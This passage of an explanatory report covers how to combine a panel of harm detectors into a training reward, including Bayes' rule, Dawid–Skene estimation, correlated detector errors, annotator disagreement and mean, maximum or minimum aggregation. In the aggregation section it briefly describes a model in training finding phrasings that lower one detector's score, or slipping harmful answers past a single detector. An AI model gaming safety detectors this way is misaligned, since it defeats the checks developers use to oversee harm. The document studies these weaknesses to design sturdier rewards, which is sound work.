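The human labels can also be wrong. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reviews a small detector's apparent mistakes on English benchmarks. Correcting the labels cut the detector's miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%, so most of its apparent misses were labelling errors. Only 3% of its apparent false flags came from wrong labels. The developers were reviewing their own product, but *GLiGuard* (2026), a report on another detector, also attributes a substantial share of apparent errors to ambiguous or doubtful labels. Calibrating against labels like these would lead the whole panel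 to label some harmless answers harmful.

### One probability from three flags

With reliable labels, a developer can count how often each detector catches harmful answers and how often it wrongly flags harmless ones. The developer can then use these rates in Bayes' rule to turn a set of flags into one probability of harm. Suppose 10% of answers are harmful and the three detectors have the following rates.

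| Detector | Harmful answers flagged | Harmless answers flagged | Effect of a flag on the odds | Effect of no flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 5% | × 16 | × 0.21 |
| B | 70% | 10% | × 7 | × 0.33 |
| C | 90% | 20% | × 4.5 | × 0.125 |

The last two columns follow from the rates. A flags 80% of harmful answers and 5% of harmless ones, so its flag is 16 times as likely on a harmful answer. Before any detector runs, the odds of harm are 1 to 9, or 0.11. If C flags an answer and the others don't, the odds become

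0.11 × 0.21 × 0.33 × 4.5 ≈ 0.035

which is a probability of about 3%. This is lower than the original 10%, because silence from A and B outweighs a flag from C. If A and C both flag the answer and B doesn't, the odds are 0.11 × 16 × 0.33 × 4.5 ≈ 2.7, and the probability is 73%. The same calculation covers all eight combinations.

| Detectors that flag the answer | Share of all answers | Probability of harm |
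|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 0.1% |
| C only | 15.9% | 3% |
| B only | 7.0% | 2% |
| A only | 3.5% | 7% |
| B and C | 3.0% | 42% |
| A and B | 0.9% | 61% |
| A and C | 3.0% | 73% |
| All three | 5.1% | 98% |

Counting flags would lose much of this information. Three of the combinations have exactly two flags, but their probabilities of harm range from 42% to 73%. When B and C flag an answer but A doesn't, the answer is still more likely harmless than harmful, because A rarely misses harm and C raises many false flags.

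The result also depends on how common harmful answers are. If half of all answers were harmful, as they might be early in training on dangerous prompts, a flag from C alone would mean a 24% chance of harm. If only 1% were harmful, the chance would be 0.3%. The developer therefore needs to update the starting odds as the trained model improves, and ideally use different odds for different kinds of prompt.

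### Estimating error rates without known answers

Labels are expensive, so a developer may have millions of answers with flags but no labels. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rates without knowing the true labels. They developed the method for patient records, where several doctors may record the same fact differently.

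Their model assumes that every item belongs to one true class and that each observer has fixed error rates for each class. It also assumes that, among items of the same class, one observer's mistakes are unrelated to another's. For three harm detectors there are seven unknowns, namely the share of harmful answers, h, and a catch rate and false-flag rate for each detector. The probability of a particular set of verdicts is

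h × (probability of A's verdict if harmful) × (B's) × (C's) + (1 − h) × (probability of A's verdict if harmless) × (B's) × (C's)

The method looks for the values that make all the observed verdicts most probable. It begins with a rough guess, such as the majority vote, and then alternates between two steps:

1. Use the current error rates to calculate each answer's probability of harm, as in the Bayes example.
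2. Use those probabilities to recalculate the share of harmful answers and each detector's error rates. An answer with a 63% chance of harm counts as 0.63 of a harmful answer and 0.37 of a harmless one.

The procedure ends when its estimates stop changing. Suppose a developer has 10,000 answers with the mix of flags in the table above, but doesn't know the detectors' true rates. A majority vote would class 1,199 of them as harmful. If that were right, A and B would each catch 75% of harmful answers and C would catch 92%. Applying Bayes' rule with these first estimates gives answers flagged by only B and C a 63% chance of being harmful, whereas the majority vote treated them as certainly harmful. The next round gives 55%, and further rounds approach the correct 42%. No one has to label any answers, because the information comes from the pattern of agreement between detectors, such as how often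 C flags an answer that neither A nor B flags.

Passonneau and Carpenter used this model on a task where people chose the meaning of a word in a sentence. They collected up to 25 labels per sentence from online workers, at less than half the cost of the conventional approach. For most sentences, the model assigned a high probability to one meaning, even for words on which trained annotators had often disagreed. A panel of three detectors provides much less evidence about each item.

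The model assumes that each answer has one true class, which fits poorly when the class is open to real dispute. It will still assign one class and count the verdicts of detectors that disagree as errors. It also needs most detectors to be better than chance, because otherwise it can't identify which of the two classes is the harmful one. A bigger problem with applying the model to detectors is its assumption that their mistakes are unrelated.

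### When detectors make the same mistakes

Suppose detector C turns out to be a copy of A. If A and C flag an answer and B doesn't, the developer has only one independent flag. Without the factor for C, the odds are 0.11 × 16 × 0.33 ≈ 0.59, so the probability of harm is 37% rather than 73%.

The Dawid–Skene method would produce a larger error. A and C never disagree, and the model can fit this perfectly only by treating their shared verdict as the truth. It would estimate that both detectors catch every harmful answer and never raise a false flag, and would give this answer a 100% chance of harm. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, warn that the usual algorithm often produces rates of exactly 0 or 1, which are rarely plausible. Their software avoids this by starting from a weak assumption that observers are right about 60% of the time.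 This makes the estimates less extreme, but they still don't account for C being a copy.

Some models are near-copies of each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. A model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and they chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. The researchers knew of no public statement linking the two models.

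Most detectors overlap only partly. To measure this, mark each detector's verdicts as 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right, then calculate the correlation between the two lists. A correlation of 0 means that their errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they fail on exactly the same answers. If each detector's error has variance σ² and the average correlation between pairs is r, the variance of the panel's average error is

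σ² × (1 + (J − 1)r) ÷ J

for J detectors. Independent detectors would have a variance of σ² ÷ J. The panel is therefore as good, by this measure, as a smaller number of independent detectors:

effective number = J ÷ (1 + (J − 1)r)

Three detectors with a correlation of r = 0.5 count as 1.5 independent detectors. Ten count as 1.8, and no number of detectors at that correlation could count as more than 2.

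In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine language models from seven companies. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair had labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the most common label as correct. The average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine models counted as 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the models were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Shared errors could also affect labels accepted because three models agree, as in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*.

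Some of these pairs are hard for people too, so part of the overlap could reflect ambiguous questions. But when Kohli looked only at the 179 pairs on which at least 80% of the people agreed, the effective number rose only to 2.67. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike, and using just one model per company didn't help either. The three most similar pairs of models all came from different companies.

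The Dawid–Skene method was less accurate than a simple majority vote on this dataset (70.7% compared with 72.0%), and it was less than one percentage point better on the dataset where it helped most. The best single model did about as well as the whole panel on the main dataset and better on the others, but a developer would need labels to identify it.

Kim and colleagues found similar overlap with a different measure. When two models both chose a wrong answer, they chose the same one 60% of the time, where random guessing among the wrong answers would give 33%. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing. Models from the same company or with the same basic design had more overlapping errors, but so did more accurate models. Replacing a panel's detectors with newer, better ones could therefore reduce errors while making the remaining ones more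 likely to be shared.

*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, shows that a panel of judges can be useful even when their errors are correlated. Its 21 judges were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones, yet together they outperformed every individual judge. The error correlation was 0.53 between judges built on the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a new family helped more than adding another prompt for the same family.

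*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a higher average correlation, 0.77, between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Forecasting probably exaggerates the correlation, though, because every sensible forecaster is wrong when an unlikely event happens.

None of these studies measured harm detectors, whose training data and content policies may differ more than those of general-purpose models. But detectors may also have more in common, since many developers fine-tune the same few language models on the same public datasets. Hu has published every system's verdict on every test item, so researchers could calculate the correlations for four detectors without rerunning them.

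Finding an error that all the detectors share requires labels, because the scores alone can't reveal it. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove this for panels of judges in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. If every detector scores an answer 0.3 too low, the scores are the same as they would be if the answer really were that much less harmful. Mistakes in the labels can also make a shared error appear where there is none, because a wrong label makes all the detectors that were right appear to fail together.

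The effective number describes the panel's average error, not the chance that every detector is wrong about a particular answer, so a developer can't put it into Bayes' rule to correct the 73%. With three detectors, the developer can estimate the probability of harm more directly by collecting labelled answers for each of the eight combinations of flags and counting how many are harmful. If people judge 37 of 100 answers flagged by only A and C to be harmful, the estimate is 37%, whether or not C is a copy. This method needs no assumption about independence, but the number of combinations doubles with every detector added, and a panel of ten would have 1,024.

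## When the people who label harm disagree

The estimate of 37 harmful answers in 100 relies on human labels being correct, but people disagree about harm too. *Bridging the Gap* (Muscato, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports agreement for three datasets in which several annotators (people who label text for training or testing) judged each item. The annotators were unanimous on 86% of a set of chatbot conversations, 69% of a set of tweets about Brexit, and 42% of a set of tweets about Covid-19, the US presidential election and Black Lives Matter.

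Researchers have developed ways to train a classifier on labels that annotators disagree on, and a developer could apply some of these methods to a panel of detectors. The comparison is limited because an annotator who finds an answer harmful may be one of the people it harms, whereas a detector isn't affected by the answer and learned to score it from other people's labels.

### Following a rulebook or giving an opinion

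Whether a disagreement between annotators is a mistake depends on their instructions. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two kinds of labelling in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. In prescriptive labelling, annotators apply written guidelines regardless of their own opinions. If they disagree, somebody has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are unclear, and the people in charge should correct the label or rewrite the rule. In descriptive labelling, annotators give their own opinions, so their disagreement is part of what is being measured, and reducing it to one label discards that information.

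Röttger and colleagues tested the difference with 200 tweets and 60 annotators, split at random into three groups of 20. The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and agreed 73.9% of the time on average. The second group had detailed guidelines and agreed 93.7% of the time. The third had only a short definition of hate speech and agreed 72.5% of the time, no more than the first group, which gave personal opinions. Jigsaw's definition of toxicity is one sentence long, so annotators who had only that sentence were probably giving opinions too.

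High agreement means that annotators applied the guidelines consistently, but the guidelines could still be bad. Röttger and colleagues accept that writing guidelines means choosing one belief, and that this can exclude minority views if nobody who holds those views takes part. Descriptive labelling needs dozens or even hundreds of annotators to give a fair picture of opinion on a single text, and most datasets have only a handful per text. There is also no right answer to check labels against, so a careless label looks the same as a sincere one.

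*A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) argues that some disagreement shrinks when annotators get missing context, more time or relevant expertise, while disagreement that comes from different beliefs remains. In principle, then, more information can separate the two.

A developer who trains a model to follow a written content policy needs prescriptive labels, which annotators assign by applying that policy. If 30% of the annotators call an answer harmful, the developer should find out why before rewarding or penalising it. If the 30% came from an opinion survey, it may be an accurate measure of opinion that needs no correction, and the developer has to decide how much weight to give it. Röttger and colleagues complain that most datasets leave it unclear which kind of labels they contain.

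### Who finds a conversation unsafe

For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States rate the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. They excluded 19 people for low-quality work, leaving 104 ratings of each conversation. They counted a rating as unsafe if the person answered yes to any of 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems.

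In one conversation, the user proposes looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the user returns. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García et al., 2023) reports that 61 of the 104 annotators rated the conversation unsafe, 35 rated it safe, and the rest were unsure. Among the 23 Black annotators, 70% rated it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White annotators. A majority vote of all the annotators would label the conversation unsafe, but a majority vote of the White annotators alone would not.

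Homan and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, and the groups are small, so the gap may be larger than usual. In a statistical analysis of 1,340 conversations and 252 annotators, including some in India, they also found that ratings varied with race, gender and age, often in combination. For example, race and gender interacted strongly among South Asian and East Asian women.

How researchers clean such data can affect the result. Homan and colleagues looked for unreliable annotators partly by flagging those who disagreed with the others unusually often. They inspected those people's answers before removing anyone, but a developer who skipped that check could remove a sincere minority along with the careless annotators.

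A safety expert also labelled each of the 350 conversations, and five more experts checked the label. The crowd's majority label differed from the expert label on 34% of them. In most of these cases, 30% of the whole set, the majority said safe, while the expert agreed with the outvoted annotators that the conversation was unsafe. A reward based on the crowd's majority would therefore have favoured about 105 replies that the expert considered unsafe.

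A group's average rating is a poor guide to how any one member will rate. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate a chatbot's answers to prompts about gender. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. But people also disagreed within each gender, political and racial group that the researchers compared, where chance-corrected agreement on toxicity was only 0.33 to 0.44 out of a possible 1.

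### Four ways to train on divided labels

| Method | What goes in | What comes out for a new text |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | The most common label for each text | One predicted label and a score |
| Soft label | The share of annotators who chose each label | A predicted share, such as 0.3 harmful |
| One output per annotator | Every individual label and who gave it | A predicted label from each annotator |
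| Jury learning | The same, plus annotators' backgrounds and the developer's choice of jury | The predicted jury's verdict and each juror's vote |

When annotators disagree, dataset builders usually keep the majority label. *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (Arhin, Baldini and colleagues, 2021) reports that HateXplain and SBIC, two datasets from the audits described earlier, got their final labels this way. About 80% of SBIC's annotators were White. Among its Black annotators, 17.4% voted against the final label at least once, compared with 12% of White annotators.

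Majority labels can also be inconsistent. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, describe two posts that contain the same phrase but go to different annotators. Most of the first group find the phrase offensive and most of the second don't, so the posts get opposite labels. This would happen fairly often. If 30% of people find a certain kind of answer harmful, most of a random group of three annotators will label it harmful about 22% of the time. The classifier is then trained on similar answers with different labels, and nothing in the text explains the difference.

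Soft labels avoid this by recording the share of annotators who chose a label. In Jigsaw's dataset, a comment that four of five annotators call toxic gets a label of 0.8. Arhin and colleagues say that Jigsaw and Google developed Perspective with this dataset, which suggests another reason why detectors disagree. Two detectors can both work perfectly and still give different scores if one was trained on shares and the other on majority labels. If 30% of people find a text toxic, the first should ideally score it 0.3, and the second should score it close to 0 if its labels came from large groups.

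Soft labels can help even when a text has one right answer. Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Waste a Single Annotation*, trained classifiers to recognise attitudes to Covid-19 vaccines and types of Covid-19 disinformation, then tested them mainly on texts whose annotators had agreed. Soft labels raised the F1 score from 0.669 to 0.687 for vaccine attitudes and from 0.652 to 0.677 for disinformation. The gains are small, but they show that a minority vote can indicate how difficult a text is, even when that vote is wrong.

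Davani and colleagues trained a model to predict each annotator's label separately. Their dataset had 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, each checked for hate speech by at least three of 18 annotators. One shared network reads the post, and 18 small output layers each predict one annotator's label. A majority vote of the 18 predictions scored an F1 of 0.595, compared with 0.573 for a classifier trained on majority labels. Training took 22 minutes instead of 20. When the task was recognising emotions, the method did better on only two of six. A more consistent benefit was that the spread of its predictions matched human disagreement better than an ordinary classifier's confidence did. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) takes a related approach, grouping annotators who tend to agree.

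*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer choose whose opinions count. The study used 107,620 comments, each rated by five annotators from a pool of 17,280 who had given details such as their gender, race and politics. A developer might ask for a jury of six women and six men. The software picks matching annotators at random, predicts the toxicity score each would give from 0 to 4, and averages the scores. It repeats this with many juries and reports the median result. Its predictions of individual annotators' scores were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier.

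Gordon and colleagues criticize soft labels because a developer can see from a score of 0.3 how many people object, but not who they are. Eighteen moderators of online communities designed their own juries, which had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the dataset's implicit mix of annotators. These juries changed 14% of the classifications.

Jury learning leaves the developer to decide who sits on the jury, and so how much weight each group gets. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) argues that the public should set such weights democratically, perhaps through a council with expert advisers. The jurors' votes are also only predictions. Most of the annotators labelled about 20 comments each, so the software has to rely on what it learned from other people with similar backgrounds, and it may mispredict an unusual member of a group.

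### Three classifiers trained on HateXplain

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) compared the first three methods on HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts. Three annotators labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts.

| Result on the test posts | Majority labels | Soft labels | One output per annotator |
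|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when annotators agreed | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy when annotators disagreed | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Average confidence in errors on hate/offensive splits | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

All three classifiers did much worse on disputed posts, and the one with a separate output for each annotator did worst. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that better training can't fix the labels and that annotators should rate harm on a graded scale, such as 1 to 5.

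The accuracy figures are weaker evidence for this than they look. A prediction counts as correct if it matches the majority label, so a classifier that had learned the minority's view of a disputed post would be marked wrong. Better evidence is that only about 30% of each classifier's predictions on disputed posts matched a minority label. Even that doesn't fully test the third method, because the researchers averaged its outputs, which merges the separate opinions again. They had no information about the annotators' backgrounds, so they couldn't test jury learning.

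The fall in confidence matters more for a reward. The classifier trained on majority labels was 71% confident on average when it was wrong about a hate/offensive split, so a developer who used such scores would reward or penalise contested answers too strongly. Separate outputs reduced that confidence to 50% but also made the classifier somewhat less accurate.

HateXplain's annotators highlighted the words that led to their labels, so Muhumuza and colleagues could check whether annotators who chose different labels were disagreeing or just being careless. In 58.2% of the pairs that split between "hate speech" and "offensive", at least half of the words that either person highlighted were highlighted by both. This suggests that many annotators noticed the same words but disagreed about whether they amounted to hate speech. With three annotators per post, however, one person's mistake can still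 produce a two-to-one split. Arhin and colleagues also found that a single annotator labelled about 28% of the posts, so that person's habits could account for some of the pattern.

Many of these disputes wouldn't affect a detector that only separates harmful posts from harmless ones. On 405 of the 950 disputed test posts (42.6%), annotators disagreed only over whether the post was "hate speech" or "offensive". Under a content policy that forbids both, all the annotators judged these posts harmful. On the other 545 posts, about 29% of the test set, at least one annotator saw a violation and another saw nothing wrong.

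### Why agreement between detectors can mislead

Suppose three developers each collect their own labels, take majority votes and train a detector. If 30% of people find an answer harmful, most of the labels on similar texts will be "harmless" in all three datasets. All three detectors will probably give the answer a low harm score, consistent with their labels, and will appear to agree. Majority voting removed the objectors' view before training began, so no aggregation rule can recover it from the scores.

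Detectors can also disagree when people don't, for example when a paraphrase reverses a detector's verdict. The spread of a panel's scores is therefore a poor measure of human disagreement. A classifier that predicts each annotator's label separately looks more promising, although Davani and colleagues compared theirs with a single classifier's confidence, not with a panel. Prompting a general-purpose language model to imagine other viewpoints may not be enough. When Muscato and colleagues tried this with four models, the prompts improved predictions of the majority label, but the models did not reproduce the range of individual labels well.

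Fairness is a reason for a developer to consider the judgments of annotators who are usually outvoted, but not to count an inaccurate detector, which the developer can recalibrate or drop without wronging anyone. Giving each detector a vote, as if it were a person, can even be unfair to people. If two of three detectors were trained on the same dataset, the annotators of that dataset effectively get two votes while all other annotators get one.

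A detector's score can still reflect a view that deserves weight. In the earlier example, only detector C gave the disputed answer a high harm score. If C learned from the labels of people whom such answers target, that score may be the only trace of their judgement in the panel, but if C only reacts to certain words, the score deserves no special protection. The panel's scores are the same in both cases, so the developer needs to know who labelled C's training data and what instructions they had.

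### The reward when 30% of people object

Suppose 100 people judge the disputed answer directly and 30 find it harmful. The majority label gives it a reward of 1 and the soft label gives 0.7. A third rule protects the worst-off group by calculating a reward for each group and using the lowest. If the 30 objectors make up one whole group, the reward is 0. If they are spread evenly across groups, 30% of each group objects and the reward is 0.7.

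What training does with these numbers depends on the other answers to the prompt. Assume that nobody objects to the plain helpful answer or the refusal, and that everybody objects to the harmful answer. Group-relative training then gives the disputed answer these advantages, with the 30 objectors in one group:

| Rule | Reward | Advantage among all four answers | Advantage if the harmful answer is absent |
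|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 1 | +0.58 | 0 |
| Soft label | 0.7 | +0.06 | −1.41 |
| Worst-off group | 0 | −1.00 | −1.41 |

When the group includes the harmful answer, the soft label looks like a compromise and leaves the disputed answer's probability almost unchanged. Without the harmful answer, the soft label discourages the disputed answer exactly as strongly as the worst-off rule, because the disputed answer is now the only one below the mean and dividing by the standard deviation makes a gap of 0.3 count as much as a gap of 1. This second situation will become more common as training makes clearly harmful answers rarer. A developer who wants 0.7 to remain a mild penalty could leave out the division. The disputed answer would then get −0.20 under the soft label and −0.67 under the worst-off rule.

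The majority label makes most sense when annotators are applying a rulebook and the 30% are mistakes. If each annotator independently mislabels such answers 30% of the time, a majority of five will be right about 84% of the time. But the same vote discards the 30% just as reliably when they are sincere objections. For this reason, *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labelling, calls majority voting a primary site of demographic discrimination.

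A soft label lets a minority influence the reward without deciding it. Ali and colleagues offer some evidence that this helps. They trained seven models on the same toxicity ratings, using five ways of handling disagreements. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than using majority labels. It also left more training data (5,475 ratings of 1,761 answers), which could explain part of the gain. The models were trained with direct preference optimisation, which compares pairs of answers and needs no separate reward. In another experiment, this method was about eight times as effective at reducing toxicity as group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), so the benefit of keeping every rating may not carry over to GRPO.

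One objection to soft labels is that a 30% minority may not hold a settled view. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) questions whether an annotator's response always reflects a stable preference, and argues that researchers lack the tools to tell when it does. If some of that minority would answer differently next week, a label of 0.7 measures opinion less exactly than it seems to.

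Another problem arises when a developer trains a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer. These models usually judge general quality, so the evidence applies to harm detectors only by analogy. The standard version, known as Bradley–Terry, uses this formula:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(reward of B − reward of A))

If 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B, the best-fitting rewards differ by 0.85, and if 95% do, they differ by 2.94. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) points out that the model represents disagreement only as a smaller gap between the rewards. It can't distinguish an answer that divides people sharply from one that everybody likes slightly better.

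Even the smaller gap may not appear in practice. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines two datasets in which annotators disagreed on 39% and 24% of the pairs. Most disagreements were about things like length and format, but refusals on safety grounds contributed to 16% of them in one dataset. Standard reward models favoured one answer on disputed pairs about as firmly as on agreed ones, even when trained on every annotator's vote. For example, one model trained on combined ratings scored the two answers 1.57 points apart on average when annotators agreed and 1.22 points apart when they didn't. A model that predicts a range of rewards for each answer was better at identifying the disputed pairs.

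Some of the preferences people share survive pooling. In an experiment in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026), most users wanted one goal and contributed ten times as much data as the users who wanted another. The reward model still scored safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour, because both groups preferred it, but it rewarded the majority's goal too highly. When 30% of people find an answer harmful, there is no shared preference to preserve, so a pooled reward is likely to reflect the view of the other 70%.

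The worst-off rule is the only one of the three that stops a large group from outvoting a small one every time. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) lists MaxMin-RLHF, a training method built on this idea, among the attempts to handle diverse preferences. (Some toxicity researchers use "worst group" in another sense. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Soft-Label Integration for Robust Toxicity Classification*, improve a classifier's results on its worst group of texts, and assume that each text has one correct label.)

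The rule's great weakness is that it gives every group a veto. If one group considers any advice about contraception harmful, the trained model learns to withhold that advice from everyone, including people who would be harmed without it. Small samples make this worse. If 30% of every group objects to an answer and a developer asks 20 people from each of five groups, the highest share among the five will average about 42% by chance alone, so a developer applying the rule will find a worst-off group where none exists.

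The developer also has to decide which groups to recognise, and Ali and colleagues found that people within a group disagree. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) avoids fixed groups by learning several reward functions whose combined outputs match the split among annotators. It then fine-tunes a separate model on each. The developer doesn't have to turn 30% into a single reward, but must still decide which model answers which user.

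## Taking the mean, the maximum or the minimum

Human labels can set the standard for harm, but people can't read every answer a model writes during training, so the reward has to come from the panel's scores. The simplest ways to combine those scores are to take their mean, maximum or minimum. Each needs no labels and can be written in one line of code.

### What each rule assumes

If J detectors give an answer the harm scores h₁ to h_J, the rules are:

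mean harm = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_J) ÷ J

maximum harm = the largest of h₁ to h_J

minimum harm = the smallest of h₁ to h_J

The mean suits detectors that measure the same harm, are about equally reliable and err in different directions, so that their errors partly cancel. With three detectors, an error in one moves the mean by a third of that error's size. But if the model being trained finds a phrasing that lowers one detector's score from 0.9 to 0, the reward still rises by 0.3, even though the other two detectors are right. Because the mean can be exploited in this way, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) don't count it as a cautious rule in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, which combines models that judge general answer quality.

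Taking the maximum works if only one detector recognises the harm. Coste and colleagues point out that the reward can't be too high if at least one member of the panel doesn't overrate the answer. But every detector's false flags also affect the reward at full strength.

Taking the maximum also inflates the harm score when detectors are noisy. Suppose each detector's score is right on average but varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of three scores will then be about 0.085 too high on average, and the highest of ten about 0.15 too high. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) used the equivalent rule for rewards, taking the lowest of three. They chose it partly because it is simple, and they concede that it is "technically miscalibrated". Group-relative training cancels the excess if it is the same for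 every answer to a prompt. But if the detectors are noisier on some answers, such as those about sexual health, those answers lose reward because of the noise alone.

Taking the minimum, by contrast, assumes that every detector will flag a harmful answer. This protects harmless answers from a detector that flags too much. But the trained model needs to get each harmful answer past only one detector, which can be a different one each time.

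If the detectors share a threshold, the maximum score exceeds it when any detector flags the answer, and the minimum exceeds it when all of them do. With three detectors, the middle score exceeds it when a majority flag the answer. The mean doesn't match any voting rule exactly, because it also depends on how far each score is from the threshold.

### False flags and misses

Suppose three detectors each flag 5% of harmless answers and miss 20% of harmful ones, and their errors are independent. The any-flag rule passes a harmless answer only if all three detectors pass it, which happens 0.95³ = 85.7% of the time, so it wrongly flags 14.3% of harmless answers. It misses a harmful answer only if all three detectors miss it, which happens 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. The last column of the table shows the results of applying each rule to 1,000 answers, 100 of them harmful.

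| Rule | False flags | Misses | Errors in 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 5% | 20% | 45 false flags, 20 misses |
| Any flags | 14.3% | 0.8% | 128 false flags, 1 miss |
| Majority flags | 0.7% | 10.4% | 7 false flags, 10 misses |
| All must flag | 0.0125% | 48.8% | 0 false flags, 49 misses |

The majority vote makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single detector. Each of the other two rules nearly eliminates one kind but greatly increases the other.

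Real classifiers show the same pattern. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used three set-ups of one language model to decide which speakers at council meetings were members of the public. Requiring two set-ups to agree gave the most reliable positives, of which 93.0% were correct. Accepting a positive from either of two set-ups found the largest share of the members of the public, 85.4%. A majority vote of the three had the best F1, 0.832.

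A developer can also use rules other than these votes. Three yes-or-no detectors can produce eight patterns of flags, and a rule can penalise or not penalise each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, searched all 256 rules for combining three Covid-19 antigen tests, assuming independent errors. Accepting any positive test would catch 97.5% of infections, with false positives in 1.3% of healthy people. Another efficient rule accepts a positive result if the most specific test is positive or if both of the others are. It would catch 84.6% of infections, with false positives in 0.003% of healthy people. A panel with one very precise detector could use the same rule.

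### How overlapping errors change the figures

Detectors often fail on the same answers, which makes every rule behave more like a single detector. One simple way to calculate the effect is to assume that all three detectors return the same verdict on some share of answers and err independently on the rest. That share then equals the correlation between their errors.

| Rule | False flags: independent / correlation 0.5 / copies | Misses: independent / correlation 0.5 / copies |
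|---|---|---|
| Any flags | 14.3% / 9.6% / 5% | 0.8% / 10.4% / 20% |
| Majority flags | 0.7% / 2.9% / 5% | 10.4% / 15.2% / 20% |
| All must flag | 0.0125% / 2.5% / 5% | 48.8% / 34.4% / 20% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the any-flag rule misses 13 times as many harmful answers as it would with independent errors, and it still wrongly flags almost twice as many harmless ones as a single detector does. The figures change with the pattern of overlap, but the inequalities that Böttcher and colleagues use give limits that hold for every pattern. The any-flag rule would wrongly flag between 5% and 15% of harmless answers and miss at most 20% of harmful ones. The all-must-flag rule would wrongly flag at most 5% of harmless answers and miss between 20% and 60% of harmful ones.

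Medical researchers have measured this effect in a stool test for bowel cancer that catches 90% of cases (*A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence*, Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024). Taking the test twice and acting on either positive result would catch 99% of cases if the errors were independent, 94.5% if their correlation were 0.5, and 92.2% if it were 0.75. In the actual data, the second test added 37 false positives per 1,000 people without cancer but caught no additional cancers, because the one patient whose cancer the first test missed tested negative again. The data included only ten cancers, so the true gain could be larger than zero. The false positive rate is much more certain because it is based on 1,299 people.

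The correlation was also higher among patients with cancer (0.67) than among the others (0.48). A panel of detectors could likewise have misses that overlap more than its false flags do. The any-flag rule would then provide little protection but still produce most of its false flags. A developer therefore needs to measure the correlation separately on harmful and harmless answers.

Correlated errors also make majority votes less accurate. Kohli calculated that the nine-model panel described earlier would have been about 94% accurate, instead of 72%, if its members had erred independently, after allowing for the difficulty of each question.

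Safety judges may overlap less than this. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) looked at clear cases on which four language-model judges unreasonably changed their verdicts. For each pair of judges, it divided the number of cases on which both changed by the number on which at least one did, and the result was always below 0.2. Two independent judges that each changed their verdict on 30% of cases would score about 0.18, so the scores are consistent with independence if such changes were common. If they were rare, a score near 0.2 would still mean a fair amount of overlap. The result also concerns only unstable verdicts, and perfectly stable judges can still be wrong about the same cases.

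### Choosing a rule from the costs

The best rule depends on how bad each mistake is. Let F be the cost of penalising a harmless answer and M the cost of failing to penalise a harmful one. If an answer has probability p of being harmful, penalising it costs (1 − p) × F on average, and leaving it alone costs p × M. Penalising is cheaper when

p > F ÷ (F + M)

*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) traces this principle to Elkan's 2001 work. The threshold is one half if a miss and a false flag are equally bad, and one third if a miss is twice as bad.

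The threshold explains when each vote is appropriate. With the three independent detectors above, and 10% of answers harmful, Bayes' rule gives these probabilities:

| Detectors that flag the answer | Probability of harm |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| One | 7.3% |
| Two | 85.7% |
| Three | 99.8% |

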